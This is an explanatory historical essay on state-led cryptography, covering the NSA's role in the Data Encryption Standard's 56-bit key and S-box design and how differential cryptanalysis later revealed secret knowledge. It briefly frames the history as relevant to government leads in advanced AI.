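# When governments led industry: cryptography, signals intelligence and the prospect for advanced AI

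## What is cryptography, and what would it mean for a state to be ahead in it?

Cryptography is the practice of disguising messages so that only the intended reader can recover them. From the Second World War until the early 1970s, a handful of government agencies did most of the serious work on it in the West, nearly all of it in secret. The best known are the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its British counterpart, the Government Communications Headquarters (GCHQ). Their mathematicians knew things about making and breaking codes that universities and companies discovered only later, in some cases many years later. This history is relevant again because private companies now build the most capable artificial intelligence, and governments are asking whether their security agencies could gain a similar lead in that field.

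### Ciphers, keys and attacks

A cipher is a rule for scrambling text. In the Caesar cipher every letter moves three places along the alphabet, so A becomes D and "attack" becomes "dwwdfn". Anyone who learns the rule can read every message sent with it. *New Directions in Cryptography* (Diffie and Hellman, 1976) describes how later designers avoided this problem by dividing a cipher into a general method, which an enemy may well steal, and a key, a short secret that the users can change. For a shifting cipher the method is "move every letter the same number of places" and the key is the number of places.

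A shifting cipher has only 25 useful keys, so an eavesdropper can try them all in a few minutes. Trying every key until one works is called a brute-force attack. Cryptographers measure resistance to it by key length, counted in bits (binary digits). A key of n bits has 2^n possible values, so every extra bit doubles the work. *The First Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* (Diffie, 1988) gives the example of a 20-bit key, which has about a million possible values. A computer that tests ten thousand keys a second finds the right one in about a minute. At the same speed, a 56-bit key, the length used in the Data Encryption Standard (DES) that the US government adopted in 1977, would take more than 100,000 years on average. A million such computers working in parallel would need about six weeks. Whether a key is long enough therefore depends on how much computing power the attacker can afford.

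A long key doesn't guarantee security either. Suppose a cipher replaces each letter with one from a scrambled alphabet. There are about 4 × 10^26 ways to scramble the alphabet, billions of times the number of 56-bit keys, yet puzzle-solvers break these ciphers with a pencil. The letter e makes up about 13 percent of English text, so the most common symbol in a long message probably stands for e, and solvers can work out the other letters from there. Cryptanalysis is the study of shortcuts like this one, which break a cipher without the key.

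A cipher's security also depends on how much text the attacker has. Diffie and Hellman pointed out that the three letters XMD, in a cipher of this kind, could mean "now", "and" or "the", and the attacker can't tell which. A longer message usually has only one sensible reading, so the sender is protected only by the amount of computation needed to find it. They called a task computationally infeasible when that amount is finite but impossibly large. Most ciphers in practical use depend on such infeasibility, which mathematicians have rarely managed to prove. People instead trust a cipher because skilled attackers have tried to break it and failed, preferably under conditions that favoured them. In the harshest of these, the chosen-plaintext attack, the attacker gets the target to encrypt messages the attacker has chosen. Diffie and Hellman's example is a firm that sends a proposal to a competitor,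 expecting the competitor to encipher it and forward it to headquarters. The public can judge a cipher only by the attempts it hears about, so if the best cryptanalysts work in secret, a weak cipher may look strong to everybody else.

DES is a block cipher, which means it scrambles data in fixed-size blocks, each 64 bits, or eight typed characters. "PAY $100" and "PAY $900" each fill one block and differ by one character, but their encrypted forms look unrelated. The cipher that the US government now recommends, set out in NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001), uses blocks of 128 bits and keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

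A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string of fixed length, without using a key. The string is easy to compute, but working back from it to the input is infeasible. The simplest use is for passwords, an idea that Diffie traced to Roger Needham of Cambridge University. The computer stores only the hash of each password. When a user logs in, it hashes what the user typed and compares the result with the stored hash, so a thief who copies the stored hashes still has no password to type. A good hash function also makes it infeasible to find two documents with the same hash, so people can sign the hash of a contract instead of the contract itself.

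In all the ciphers so far, the sender and the receiver share one secret key, which somebody has to carry from one to the other. A network of n people has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, each needing its own key, so a hundred people need about 5,000 keys and a thousand need about half a million. Public-key encryption removes the need to carry keys. Each person has one key that locks messages and another that unlocks them, and nobody can feasibly work out the second from the first. Diffie compared the result to a telephone directory that lists everyone's locking key next to their name. A stranger can look up a key and encrypt a message with it, and only the person holding the matching secret key can read it. The mathematics relies on operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. Multiplying 61 by 53 to get 3,233 takes a moment, but finding 61 and 53 from 3,233 takes longer. With primes hundreds of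 digits long, the multiplication stays easy while the reverse becomes exceedingly hard.

### The agencies and the NSA's two jobs

President Truman created the NSA in 1952 with a Top Secret directive, building on American codebreaking efforts that had grown quickly once the war showed the value of reading Japanese messages. In 1976, a US Senate committee described the agency's two duties in *National Security Agency Surveillance Affecting Americans*. The first was signals intelligence, which meant intercepting foreign communications and other signals, such as those from radars and missiles, and breaking their encryption where necessary. The second was communications security, which meant supplying the US government with ciphers and procedures for using them safely. The NSA still describes its mission in these two parts, though it now calls the second cybersecurity. Britain's GCHQ, which grew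 out of the wartime codebreaking centre at Bletchley Park, also does both.

An agency that both protects its own country's communications and reads those of other countries can find the two jobs in conflict. Suppose an NSA analyst finds a weakness in a cipher that both American banks and a foreign ministry use. If the agency warns the banks, the ministry will probably hear of it and switch ciphers. If the agency keeps quiet, it can read the ministry's messages, but any other country that finds the weakness can read them too, and may also read the banks' messages.

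This tension hardly arose for the government's own ciphers. An internal NSA history of communications security, finished in 1981 and later declassified, gives both a defensive and an offensive reason for keeping a cipher's design secret: secrecy slows down Soviet analysts, and it avoids teaching foreign governments how to build a better cipher. The tension did arise for public ciphers, because staff deciding whether to release information had to ask whether it would help a foreign target protect itself. The history's author wrote of DES that the agency was "not interested in educating the world at large in the best we can do". But the author also judged DES very strong and recorded that the NSA's director had endorsed it for some classified traffic. The conflict therefore did not have to produce a weak public cipher, though it gave outsiders good reason to wonder whether it had.

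The civilian agency involved was the National Bureau of Standards (NBS), part of the US Department of Commerce and later renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a 1965 law authorized NBS to recommend uniform data-processing standards for federal purchasing. NBS was new to cryptography. It hired Dennis Branstad in 1973 to lead a computer security project, and its staff then worked on DES with people from IBM and the NSA, according to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*.

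### From state monopoly to commercial need

According to the NSA history, the agency had a near-monopoly on cryptography in the United States by the early 1950s and kept it until about 1970. Governments had begun designing their own ciphers, which left commercial makers with little to sell, and most of the few remaining makers were abroad, particularly in Switzerland. Little serious work on breaking ciphers appeared in print. Diffie and Hellman complained in 1976 of a "nearly total government monopoly" that had discouraged outsiders from entering the field.

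Computers widened the demand for encryption. IBM decided in 1966 to offer its customers data security through encryption, according to *Block-Ciphers*, a textbook chapter on the period. One early result was a cipher named LUCIFER, which helped Lloyds Bank in Britain run some of the first cash machines, according to IBM's company history page *Data security & privacy (DS&P)*. A cash machine exchanges messages with a distant computer over lines that a thief might tap, so the bank needs to keep the messages private and detect forgeries. Diffie and Hellman added that cheap digital hardware had made good encryption affordable for such uses. The NSA history mentions oil companies guarding industrial secrets, growing computer fraud against banks, and a 1974 privacy law that required federal agencies to protect the personal records they held, many of which now travelled between computers. None of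 these users could simply adopt an NSA cipher, because the agency's designs were secret and its ciphers had to be handled under military rules.

### Knowledge, means and access

A state can be ahead in cryptography because its staff know something nobody outside has found, such as a method of attack or a new type of cipher, or because it has more resources. The brute-force figures above show how much resources can matter, since an agency with a million fast machines can break a cipher that a university cannot, using a method that both understand. Martin Hellman recalled in *An Overview of Public Key Cryptography* (2002) that colleagues thought him crazy to enter a field where the NSA "had had a megabudget for decades". Money tends to produce knowledge, though not evenly. Diffie and Hellman thought that professionals had always been far ahead at breaking ciphers, while new kinds of cipher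 had mostly come from amateurs. Their example was the rotor machine, the most noted cipher device of the century, which four amateurs invented separately.

An agency can also be ahead because it has access to messages that others never see. From August 1945 to May 1975, the NSA and the Army unit that preceded it received copies of international telegrams from three American telegraph companies under a programme codenamed SHAMROCK. The Senate committee estimated that in later years NSA analysts reviewed about 150,000 of these messages a month. The NSA told the committee that the programme was originally meant to collect the enciphered telegrams of foreign targets, but the companies also handed over ordinary telegrams, which required no codebreaking.

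A designer can even build secret access into a cipher. Diffie and Hellman described a "trap-door" cipher, whose designer keeps back a piece of information that lets him break it after selling it. They noted that this takes no superior skill in codebreaking, since a designer who lost the information would be no better able to break the cipher than anyone else.

Advantages in knowledge, means and access look alike from outside, because in each case the agency reads the message, but they end differently. An advantage in knowledge can vanish on the day somebody publishes the result. An advantage in means shrinks as computers get cheaper, unless the agency keeps spending, and access lasts only as long as the cable, the company or the hidden trap door remains available. So even if the NSA once read some country's traffic, that is weak evidence that it understood ciphers better than outsiders did.

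### A lead, standing, and how to detect a secret

From here on, a "lead" means knowing or being able to do something technical that outsiders do not know or cannot do. A body has "standing" when others defer to its technical judgment in making rules. In the 1970s the NSA lost some standing but kept its lead largely intact. By mid-1976 academics were criticising it bitterly in public, and after the Watergate scandal people asked whether an intelligence agency should have charge of citizens' privacy. In November 1977 a directive from President Carter left the Secretary of Defense responsible for protecting national security information and made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for protecting everything else. In its own history four years later, the agency still claimed a "head start", though "no monopoly on brains".

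In 2000, NIST announced that Rijndael, an entry by two Belgian cryptographers, had won its competition to choose the AES cipher. NIST had not designed the cipher and, as far as anyone knows, did not have better cryptanalysts than the entrants. Its choice carried weight because the entrants and the eventual users accepted it as the judge.

A state's standing in cryptography is easy to observe from who writes the rules and who follows them, but a hidden lead is much harder to observe. Here, a secret lead counts as shown when outsiders independently find a result that an agency already held in secret, or when the secret record itself comes out. The two kinds of evidence work best together. If, for example, a classified memorandum of 1960 describes an attack and a university team publishes the same attack in 1972, the lead lasted twelve years. The university paper alone would not show that anyone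 was ahead. Evidence from inside is also needed, whether a document, an admission by someone who took part, or a design choice that makes sense only if the designer knew of the attack. Public-key encryption meets the test, since GCHQ released papers in 1997 showing that its staff had reached the idea before Diffie and Hellman published it. GCHQ called the idea "non-secret encryption", a phrase that Bomgardner reused in *Non-Secret Encryption*, a profile of Diffie for the NSA's Center for Cryptologic History.

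The test cannot count leads that never come to light, and agencies have a lasting reason to keep them secret. In response to cynics, the NSA history says that the agency was not breaking DES. On whether it could, the answer given is "I don't know; if I did I wouldn't tell you." A "no" would show opponents the upper limit of the agency's skill and a "yes" would show them a lower limit, and either would help them judge their own ciphers. Even the declassified copy of the history has passages cut out.

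The known cases of a state being ahead are a minimum. They also overrepresent old secrets and results that outsiders later reached themselves, which agencies then had much less reason to hide. An agency's silence is not a sign of hidden abilities, because an agency without any would also have reason to stay silent, since admitting this would tell its opponents that their ciphers were safe.

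## What did the NSA change in the Data Encryption Standard?

DES is the best-documented case of the NSA helping to shape a cipher for public use, largely because outsiders started arguing about it while it was still a draft. They suspected the agency of shortening the key so that it could try every possible key, a suspicion that has turned out to be mostly right. They also suspected it of planting a weakness in the S-boxes, the small lookup tables on which much of the cipher's strength depends, but the evidence suggests that the agency's influence made the cipher stronger.

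### From the first call to the standard

On 15 May 1973, NBS published a request for encryption algorithms in the Federal Register, the US government's official gazette. Smid and Branstad (1988), who both worked at NBS, recalled in *The Data Encryption Standard* that the replies showed interest in a standard but very little publicly available technology to base one on. The bureau asked the NSA to evaluate any ciphers that came in, or to supply one if none did.

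According to *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a classified history written for the NSA, the agency began to design its own cipher. Then Howard Rosenblum, the NSA's deputy director for research and engineering, learned that Walter Tuchman of IBM was reworking LUCIFER, the cipher IBM had supplied to Lloyds Bank, for general use. The NSA gave Tuchman a security clearance and brought him in to work on the new version with its own staff.

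IBM and the NSA had already clashed over this line of work. In 1971, IBM applied for a patent on a block cipher by Horst Feistel, the researcher behind LUCIFER. Konheim, Feistel's manager at IBM Research, recalled in *The Impetus to Creativity in Technology* that the NSA took an interest in the application and that the government put it under a secrecy order on 17 October 1973, then lifted the order four weeks later. He found the order ludicrous because Feistel had already made his ideas public. Victor Siber, an IBM patent lawyer, suspected that the government wanted the order to gain a bargaining advantage.

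NBS repeated its call on 27 August 1974, and this time IBM submitted its cipher, which the NSA evaluated. On 17 March 1975 NBS published the whole algorithm, along with IBM's offer of royalty-free licences, and in August it asked the public for comments. Martin Hellman sent his on 22 October. He and Whitfield Diffie thought the cipher "probably secure against commercial assault" but feared that an intelligence organisation could break it.

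NBS responded with two workshops. The first, in August 1976, dealt with the cost of a machine that could try every key. The second dealt with the mathematics of the cipher and the possibility of a hidden trap door. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's staff report, *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), dates the second workshop to September 1977, which is probably a mistake for 1976. Konheim put both workshops in 1976, and Smid and Branstad wrote that NBS decided to publish the cipher unchanged straight after them. The standard appeared on 15 January 1977 and became official that July, with a review due every five years.

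### Why a standards bureau deferred to an intelligence agency

NBS had the legal authority to set a standard but could barely judge a cipher, because so little cryptography was done outside the secret agencies. Even IBM struggled to find help. Konheim invited Arne Beurling, a Swedish mathematician who had broken a German cipher machine during the war, to lecture on codebreaking, but Beurling kept quiet because of his old ties to Swedish signals intelligence. Konheim concluded that his department would have to evaluate its cipher itself.

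NBS officials went to the NSA because they knew of its experience, and they had nowhere else in government to get a second opinion. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, faced the same shortage of expertise. It had agreed to let the NSA help review cryptography proposals because it considered the agency the only part of the government with competent expertise in the subject. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence reported this as the NSF's opinion and did not dispute it.

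The request created a conflict between the NSA's two jobs, reading foreign communications and protecting American ones, and its staff disagreed about whether to help. Johnson's history gives both sides in a fuller copy that the NSA released some years after a heavily cut one. Those against helping worried that a good public cipher might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. But the NSA had recently discovered that the Soviet Union was intercepting the telephone calls of US government offices and defence companies on a large scale. This supported Frank Rowlett's argument, which he had made since the Second World War, that protecting one's own communications matters more in the long run than reading the enemy's.

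Once the NSA had decided to take part, the debate turned to limiting the damage. A single influential standard might drive out competing ciphers, leaving codebreakers with fewer to break. Staff also asked whether a public cipher could be strong enough to resist everything short of a massive brute-force attack, yet weak enough for very sophisticated and expensive techniques to work. According to Johnson, NSA scientists went back and forth between the two agencies while working on the problem.

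### The Senate staff's findings

By late 1977 the press was carrying claims that the NSA had weakened DES and harassed academic cryptographers, and the committee's staff began a classified study. They interviewed people from the NSA, NBS, the NSF, the Defense Department, IBM and the main professional body for electrical engineers, and read more than 200 pages of documents. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence published an unclassified summary in April 1978. On the design of DES it found:

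- The NSA "convinced IBM that a reduced key size was sufficient".
- The NSA "indirectly assisted in the development of the S box structures".
- The NSA certified that, to the best of its knowledge, the final algorithm had no statistical or mathematical weaknesses.
- The NSA did not tamper with the design in any way. IBM invented the algorithm, made all the pertinent decisions about it, and agreed that the key was more than adequate for the commercial uses DES was meant for.

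Johnson called this a "clean bill of health" for the agency, and noted that it did little to calm the academics. They had some reason to remain unconvinced. Most of the people who knew what had happened worked for the NSA or IBM, and the four-page published summary did not include the key's length before it was reduced or what the NSA had asked for.

### How the key came to be 56 bits long

According to Johnson's history, the NSA worked closely with IBM to strengthen the cipher against every attack except brute force, while trying to persuade IBM to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. They settled on 56 bits. In the copy that the NSA released in 2007, censors had removed this passage except for the end of a sentence about a compromise on a 56-bit key. The NSA later released a fuller copy that includes the rest.

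Johnson and the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence both describe the NSA pressing for a shorter key, but they differ over the reason. According to the committee, the agency persuaded IBM that a shorter key was good enough. According to Johnson, it pushed for a key shorter than IBM would accept, at a time when its staff were looking for a cipher that a rich and determined attacker could still break. IBM may well have believed that 56 bits were enough for banks, in which case the committee's sentence is accurate. But the sentence omits the search for a breakable cipher, which would have mattered most to the critics.

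Tuchman remembered it differently, telling Konheim by email about forty years later that limits on chip design had determined the key size. In *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, Coppersmith (1994) recalled that the IBM team he belonged to made the S-boxes as large as it could while still fitting DES on a single chip with 1974 technology, but he did not give that as a reason for the key length. According to Smid and Branstad, users and manufacturers at the NBS workshops agreed that a longer key would have cost little extra, but they worried that any change in key length might stop them from exporting their products to all potential markets.

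Johnson's version is more believable because he was writing for readers with security clearances and had no obvious reason to invent a request that embarrassed his own employer. His exact figures are a little less certain. His notes cite papers from the deputy director's files, a draft history and a 1996 article in the agency's in-house journal, so he was probably relying at least partly on other people's summaries of the talks. Chip space and commercial interest may each have made IBM more willing to give way. Siber, the patent lawyer, thought IBM stood to gain if its cipher became the federal standard.

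### What eight bits were worth

In a letter of October 1975, Hellman described an attack using a special-purpose machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, or 10^12 in total. He estimated that the machine would cost $20 million. The table shows how long a search at that speed would take for three key lengths. The last column keeps his other assumptions but changes the number of chips so that every search takes 20 hours.

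| Key length | Possible keys | Full search at 10^12 keys a second | Price of a machine that takes 20 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 bits | 2.8 × 10^14 | about 5 minutes | about $80,000 |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 20 hours | $20 million |
| 64 bits | 1.8 × 10^19 | 213 days | about $5 billion |

On average the attacker finds the key halfway through the search, so a 56-bit key would last about ten hours. Diffie and Hellman also pointed to a symmetry in DES that would halve the work again in some situations.

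The prices show why they cared so much about eight bits in either direction. Smid and Branstad quoted their argument that eight more bits would "appear to outstrip even the intelligence agencies' budgets", while eight fewer would expose the cipher to almost any organisation of reasonable size. On Hellman's figures, the 48-bit key that the NSA wanted would have left American banks open to attack by criminals and business rivals as well as governments. At 56 bits, the likely attackers were governments and perhaps a few very large companies.

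Others at the first workshop doubted that anyone could build such a machine soon. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence recorded several estimates:

- NBS officials said that a search would take 17,000 years on the machines they had, which works out at roughly 130,000 keys a second.
- Most participants thought that special equipment would take two to ten years to build, would cost $10 million to $12 million, and would then need between six months and ten years to try every key. That implies somewhere between 230 million and 4.6 billion keys a second, at least 200 times slower than Hellman's machine.
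- One scientist argued that by 1990 a $72 million machine could do the job in a day. That is about 830 billion keys a second, close to Hellman's rate.

Everyone agreed on the number of possible keys but disagreed about hardware, particularly how quickly chips would improve. The committee declined to settle the dispute. It reported that the overwhelming majority of the scientists its staff consulted thought DES was more than adequate for at least five to ten years, given the unclassified data it would protect. It also noted that the NSA had recommended DES to the Federal Reserve Board for transferring funds. The users and manufacturers at the workshops were content with DES for ten to fifteen years.

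In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, publicly tested DES by building a key-search machine for less than $250,000, which found a key in 56 hours. The machine tested about 90 billion keys a second, a tenth of the speed Hellman had assumed, at about an eightieth of the cost he had estimated. A full search would have taken about nine days, so finding the key in 56 hours was somewhat lucky. At that speed, trying every 48-bit key would have taken under an hour, and trying every 64-bit key more than six years.

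By then DES had outlasted the committee's estimate of five to ten years, at least against attackers who published their results. Diffie and Hellman, however, had worried about an attacker with a large budget and good reason to keep its results secret. Nobody outside the NSA has established whether the agency built a machine to search for DES keys in the 1970s or 1980s.

By 1998 the short key was also in use all over the world. Some codebreakers had rightly feared that a good standard would spread abroad, and a 1994 study counted 1,952 products in 33 countries. Johnson wrote that the NSA had proposed a more sophisticated cipher in 1987, but the banks had invested heavily in DES and asked to keep DES for the time being.

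### The S-boxes

DES splits each 64-bit block into two 32-bit halves and processes them in sixteen rounds. In each round, the cipher expands one half to 48 bits by repeating some bits, combines it with 48 bits chosen from the key, and feeds the result to eight S-boxes, six bits to each. Each S-box is a fixed table that maps six bits to four. The cipher then shuffles the resulting 32 bits and combines them with the other half of the block.

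The security of DES depends on eight small tables. All the other steps are linear, which means roughly that each output bit is a sum of certain input bits. An attacker could solve a wholly linear cipher much as one solves a set of simultaneous equations.

NBS printed the tables in full, but neither it nor IBM explained how the designers had chosen the numbers. Critics pointed out that whoever chose them might have hidden a trap door in them. Participants at the second workshop judged the algorithm sound and found no trap door, though some complained that they could not assess it fully while IBM withheld some of its design criteria. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, IBM replied that the NSA's testing had revealed sensitive information, which the agency had asked it not to discuss.

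Coppersmith presented the S-boxes as IBM's work. He named ten IBM developers, including himself, and wrote only that the NSA "provided technical advice". He also published the design criteria, one of which required that no output bit be close to a linear function of the input bits. He explained that the designers had kept the criteria secret after discussions with the NSA because publishing them would have revealed differential cryptanalysis, a powerful attack that had not yet appeared in the open literature. Tuchman's email is consistent with this account. He believed that the NSA wanted the criteria kept secret, and he credited IBM's own researchers with finding the attack.

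Konheim has long been quoted as saying that IBM sent the S-boxes to Washington and got back different ones, which then passed IBM's tests. He did not repeat this in his later paper. He wrote there that IBM had hired two outside consultants, Edward Glazer and James Simons, to look for weaknesses, and that neither found evidence of the rumoured NSA back door. Simons found no attack much better than trial and error. However, Konheim gave no date for Simons's report, so Simons may have examined an earlier version of the cipher than the one NBS adopted.

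The fuller copy of Johnson's history gives the NSA a larger part than Coppersmith did, and says its staff worked closely with IBM to strengthen the S-boxes. This is also hard to reconcile with the committee's phrase "indirectly assisted", unless the committee's staff meant that the NSA tested IBM's tables and commented on them while IBM made the changes. It is hard to know how far to rely on that phrase, because a footnote in the committee's summary describes the S-box structure as the part of the algorithm that "governs the iterative process", which is a poor description of a lookup table and suggests that the staff did not understand the subject well.

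Coppersmith and Johnson also had an interest in the answer. Coppersmith admitted to strong opinions about DES and wrote partly to dispel the idea of a trap door, while Johnson was writing his own agency's history. It is also unclear from the dates who learned from whom, because Coppersmith put IBM's knowledge of the attack at 1974 or earlier, and Tuchman may already have been working with the NSA by then.

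None of them described the NSA weakening the tables. The tables had been public since 1975, so once academics rediscovered differential cryptanalysis around 1990, outsiders could test them against the attack that IBM and the NSA had kept secret.

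## How did it emerge that the NSA knew attacks the public did not?

In the late 1980s two academics in Israel, Biham and Shamir, worked out a new way to attack ciphers like DES, which they named differential cryptanalysis. *Differential Cryptanalysis of DES-like Cryptosystems* (Biham and Shamir, 1991) showed that the attack broke several other ciphers easily but was much less effective against DES. Shortly before their book on the attack went to press, Coppersmith told them that DES held up better because the IBM team had known the attack in 1974 and had designed DES to resist it.

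### Following a difference through the cipher

Differential cryptanalysis is a chosen-plaintext attack that uses pairs of messages. The contents of the messages hardly matter, as long as the two in each pair differ in a fixed set of positions. Cryptographers write the difference as a string with a 1 wherever the two messages differ and a 0 wherever they match. For example, the difference between 000001 and 110101 is 110100.

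When two messages are encrypted with the same key, mixing in the key doesn't change the difference between them. In each round of DES, a key bit of 1 flips the data bit it is combined with, and a key bit of 0 leaves it unchanged. The same positions flip in both messages, so the messages still differ in exactly the same places. The attacker therefore knows the difference between the two inputs to an S-box without knowing the inputs themselves. The steps that copy and shuffle bits move differences to predictable places, so only the S-boxes make the outcome uncertain.

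For a given input difference to an S-box there are 64 possible pairs, one for each choice of the first six-bit input. If the S-box spread its results evenly, each of the 16 possible differences between its four-bit outputs would turn up four times. Biham and Shamir (1993), in *Differential Cryptanalysis of the Data Encryption Standard*, printed the actual counts for all eight S-boxes. For the first S-box and the input difference 110100 they are:

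| Output difference | Pairs out of 64 |
|---|---|
| 0010 | 16 |
| 0111 | 12 |
| 0001 | 8 |
| 1101 | 8 |
| 0011 | 6 |
| 1000 | 6 |
| 1111 | 6 |
| 0100 | 2 |
| each of the other eight | 0 |

An attacker who guesses 0010 will be right one time in four, compared with one time in sixteen if all outcomes were equally likely. Half of the possible outcomes never happen.

The same unevenness reveals key bits. Suppose the attacker knows that the two blocks were 000001 and 110101 before the cipher mixed in the key, and that the S-box outputs differ by 1101. Only eight inputs fit, and each corresponds to one value of the six key bits that feed this S-box. If we number the possible values from 0 to 63, these eight are 7, 17, 23, 29, 35, 37, 41 and 51. A second pair, 100001 and 010101, gives the output difference 0011, which fits the values 0, 20, 23, 32, 35 and 52. Only 23 and 35 are on both lists, so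 two pairs have cut the 64 candidates to two. More pairs with the input difference 110100 can't separate them, but a pair with some other difference can.

The attacker does this in the last round, because the attacker can work out what went into that round from the encrypted message. To get the output difference, the attacker also has to know how the two messages differed a little earlier inside the machine, which nobody outside can see. So the attacker has to predict that difference, round by round, from the start.

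The probabilities multiply across rounds. In a three-round example from the book, the attacker chooses the pair so that only one S-box receives a difference in the first round, and 14 times in 64 it gives the output difference the attacker wants. The attacker has also given the other half of the block a matching difference, so the two cancel. The second round then receives two identical inputs and must give identical outputs. In the third round the original difference comes back, again with a 14 in 64 chance of the desired result. The whole pattern holds with probability 14/64 × 14/64, or about 5 percent.

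For the longer versions of DES, Biham and Shamir used a pattern that repeats every two rounds. A difference between two messages enters three neighbouring S-boxes, and all three can give the same output for both messages, so that nothing new spreads. The chances of this for the three S-boxes are 14/64, 8/64 and 10/64, which multiply to about 1 in 234. Covering thirteen rounds takes six such events, so only about one pair in 234^6, or 160 trillion (2^47.2), follows the pattern all the way.

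The pattern covers thirteen of the sixteen rounds in DES, so the attack handles the other three separately. For the first round, the attacker prepares messages in batches of 8,192, arranged so that the round's unpredictable output cancels in some pairs from every batch. For the last two rounds, the attacker works backwards from the encrypted text. More than 99.9 percent of the encrypted messages can be thrown away at once, because they could not have come from a pair that followed the pattern. The attacker derives a few possible keys from each remaining pair. If the pair followed the pattern, the true key is always among them; otherwise the keys are more or less random. The attacker tries each key on a known message until one works.

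### What the attack did to DES

Results improved a good deal between the first publication and the book. The table gives the work in powers of two. For comparison, searching all the keys takes 2^55 trials if the attacker uses the symmetry in DES that Diffie and Hellman pointed out.

| Rounds | Encryptions needed, 1991 | Chosen messages needed, 1993 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2^8 | 2^8 |
| 8 | 2^16 | 2^14 |
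| 12 | 2^43 | 2^31 |
| 15 | 2^52 | 2^47 |
| 16 (the real cipher) | 2^58 | 2^47 |

A personal computer broke the six-round version of DES in under 0.3 seconds and the eight-round version in under two minutes, but in 1991 the attack on the full cipher was still slower than trying every key. *Applied Cryptography, Second Edition*, a textbook, notes that DES has exactly sixteen rounds and that the attack was faster than trying every key on any version with fewer. The designers may have chosen sixteen rounds to resist the attack, but the design criteria Coppersmith published include no rule for the number of rounds, so the match may be a coincidence.

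By 1993 the attack beat brute force on the full cipher, at least on paper. It needed 2^47 chosen messages of eight bytes each, or 2^50 bytes (about 1.1 × 10^15) in total. Coppersmith used the slightly more exact figure of 2^47.2 messages, or about 1.3 × 10^15 bytes, which the summary of his paper gives as "more than 10^15 bytes." A bank's machine encrypting a million bytes a second would take about 36 years to process 2^50 bytes, all of which the attacker would have to supply.

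Coppersmith thought it misleading to compare the attack's 2^47 chosen messages with the number of keys. An attacker can try keys on as many of his own computers as he can afford, but the chosen messages must go through someone else's machine, which holds the secret key. For that reason, Coppersmith judged the attack infeasible.

Biham and Shamir had a partial answer. The messages need not all be encrypted under one key, because a single lucky pair is enough to reveal whichever key was in use at the time. An attacker with fewer messages has a smaller chance of success. With 2^40 of them, about nine trillion bytes, the chance is around 1 percent, and a forger of bank transfers may need to succeed only once. Even so, it would have been hard in 1993 to get a bank to encrypt that much text of the attacker's choosing without noticing. An attacker who could only listen, without choosing the messages,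 would need about 2^55 of them, which is no better than searching for the key.

### What happens when the S-boxes change

The more revealing experiments were on altered versions of DES. Biham and Shamir changed one part of the cipher at a time and worked out how many chosen messages their best attack would then need.

| Change to the S-boxes | Chosen messages needed |
|---|---|
| None | 2^47 (141 trillion) |
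| Each row refilled with the same 16 numbers in random order | 2^44 to 2^48 |
| Same S-boxes, placed in a particular different order | 2^38 (275 billion) |
| One entry changed in one S-box | 2^33 (8.6 billion) |
| S-boxes with perfectly even difference tables | 2^26 (67 million) |
| Completely random S-boxes | 2^21 (2.1 million) |

If DES had used random S-boxes, the messages needed for a successful attack would have fitted on about a dozen floppy disks. A random S-box nearly always has two inputs that differ only in the two middle bits and give the same output. Those bits feed no other S-box, so an attacker can make a difference vanish inside a single S-box, often with a probability of one in eight or better. In the real DES, a difference can vanish only if it enters at least three neighbouring S-boxes, and then the chance is 1 in 234.

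Changing just one of the 512 S-box entries in DES weakens the cipher in the same way. If somebody copies the first entry of one row over the third, two inputs that differ in one middle bit give the same output, and the chance per two rounds rises from 1 in 234 to 1 in 32. Anyone who understood the attack in 1974 and wanted a hidden weakness could have created one by changing a single number, although the change would have shown up as a repeated number in a row where every number should appear once.

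The table's row on "perfectly even" S-boxes comes from a proposal that several other researchers made after the first results appeared. To resist the attack, they suggested S-boxes in which every output difference was equally likely. This made DES about two million times easier to attack, because a difference entering one S-box could now disappear with a probability of 1 in 16. "The cure is worse than the original problem," the book concluded. Good S-boxes for DES have to account for how differences travel from one round to the next, and experts who had only just learned of the attack got this wrong.

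However, the strength of DES against differential cryptanalysis is only moderate evidence that its designers knew about the attack. Each S-box in DES has four rows of 16 entries, and every row contains each number from 0 to 15 exactly once. S-boxes that follow this rule but are otherwise random are about as strong as the real ones. A designer who had never heard of differential cryptanalysis might have adopted the rule just to make all outputs equally common. The case that the designers knew about the attack therefore depends more on the details that Coppersmith disclosed.

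### What Coppersmith disclosed

Coppersmith published eight criteria for the S-boxes and three for the shuffling step that follows them. Of the S-box criteria, these did most of the work against differential cryptanalysis:

- If the two outer input bits stay fixed, the 16 settings of the four middle bits must give 16 different outputs. (This is the rule about rows.)
- If two inputs differ in exactly one bit, or in exactly the two middle bits, their outputs must differ in at least two bits.
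- If two inputs differ in their first two bits and agree in their last two, their outputs must not be the same.
- For any input difference, no more than a quarter of the pairs may give the same output difference.
- The best chance of a difference vanishing in three neighbouring S-boxes must be as small as the designers could make it.

Together, the first three criteria force a difference to spread. If the input to one S-box differs in some round, its output differs in at least two bits, and the shuffling step sends those bits to different S-boxes in the neighbouring rounds. He calculated that, except in the special case of three neighbouring S-boxes, an attacker's pattern must involve at least 1.6 S-boxes per round on average. Each S-box involved multiplies the attacker's chance of success by at most a quarter.

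The published S-boxes fit this list closely. In the table of counts for the first S-box, the largest number outside the trivial row for identical inputs is the 0010 entry shown earlier, which is 16 out of 64, exactly the permitted quarter. The six rows for single-bit input differences contain only zeros in the five columns where the outputs differ in fewer than two bits, 30 entries in all. Only about a fifth of the entries in the whole table are zero, so this did not happen by chance.

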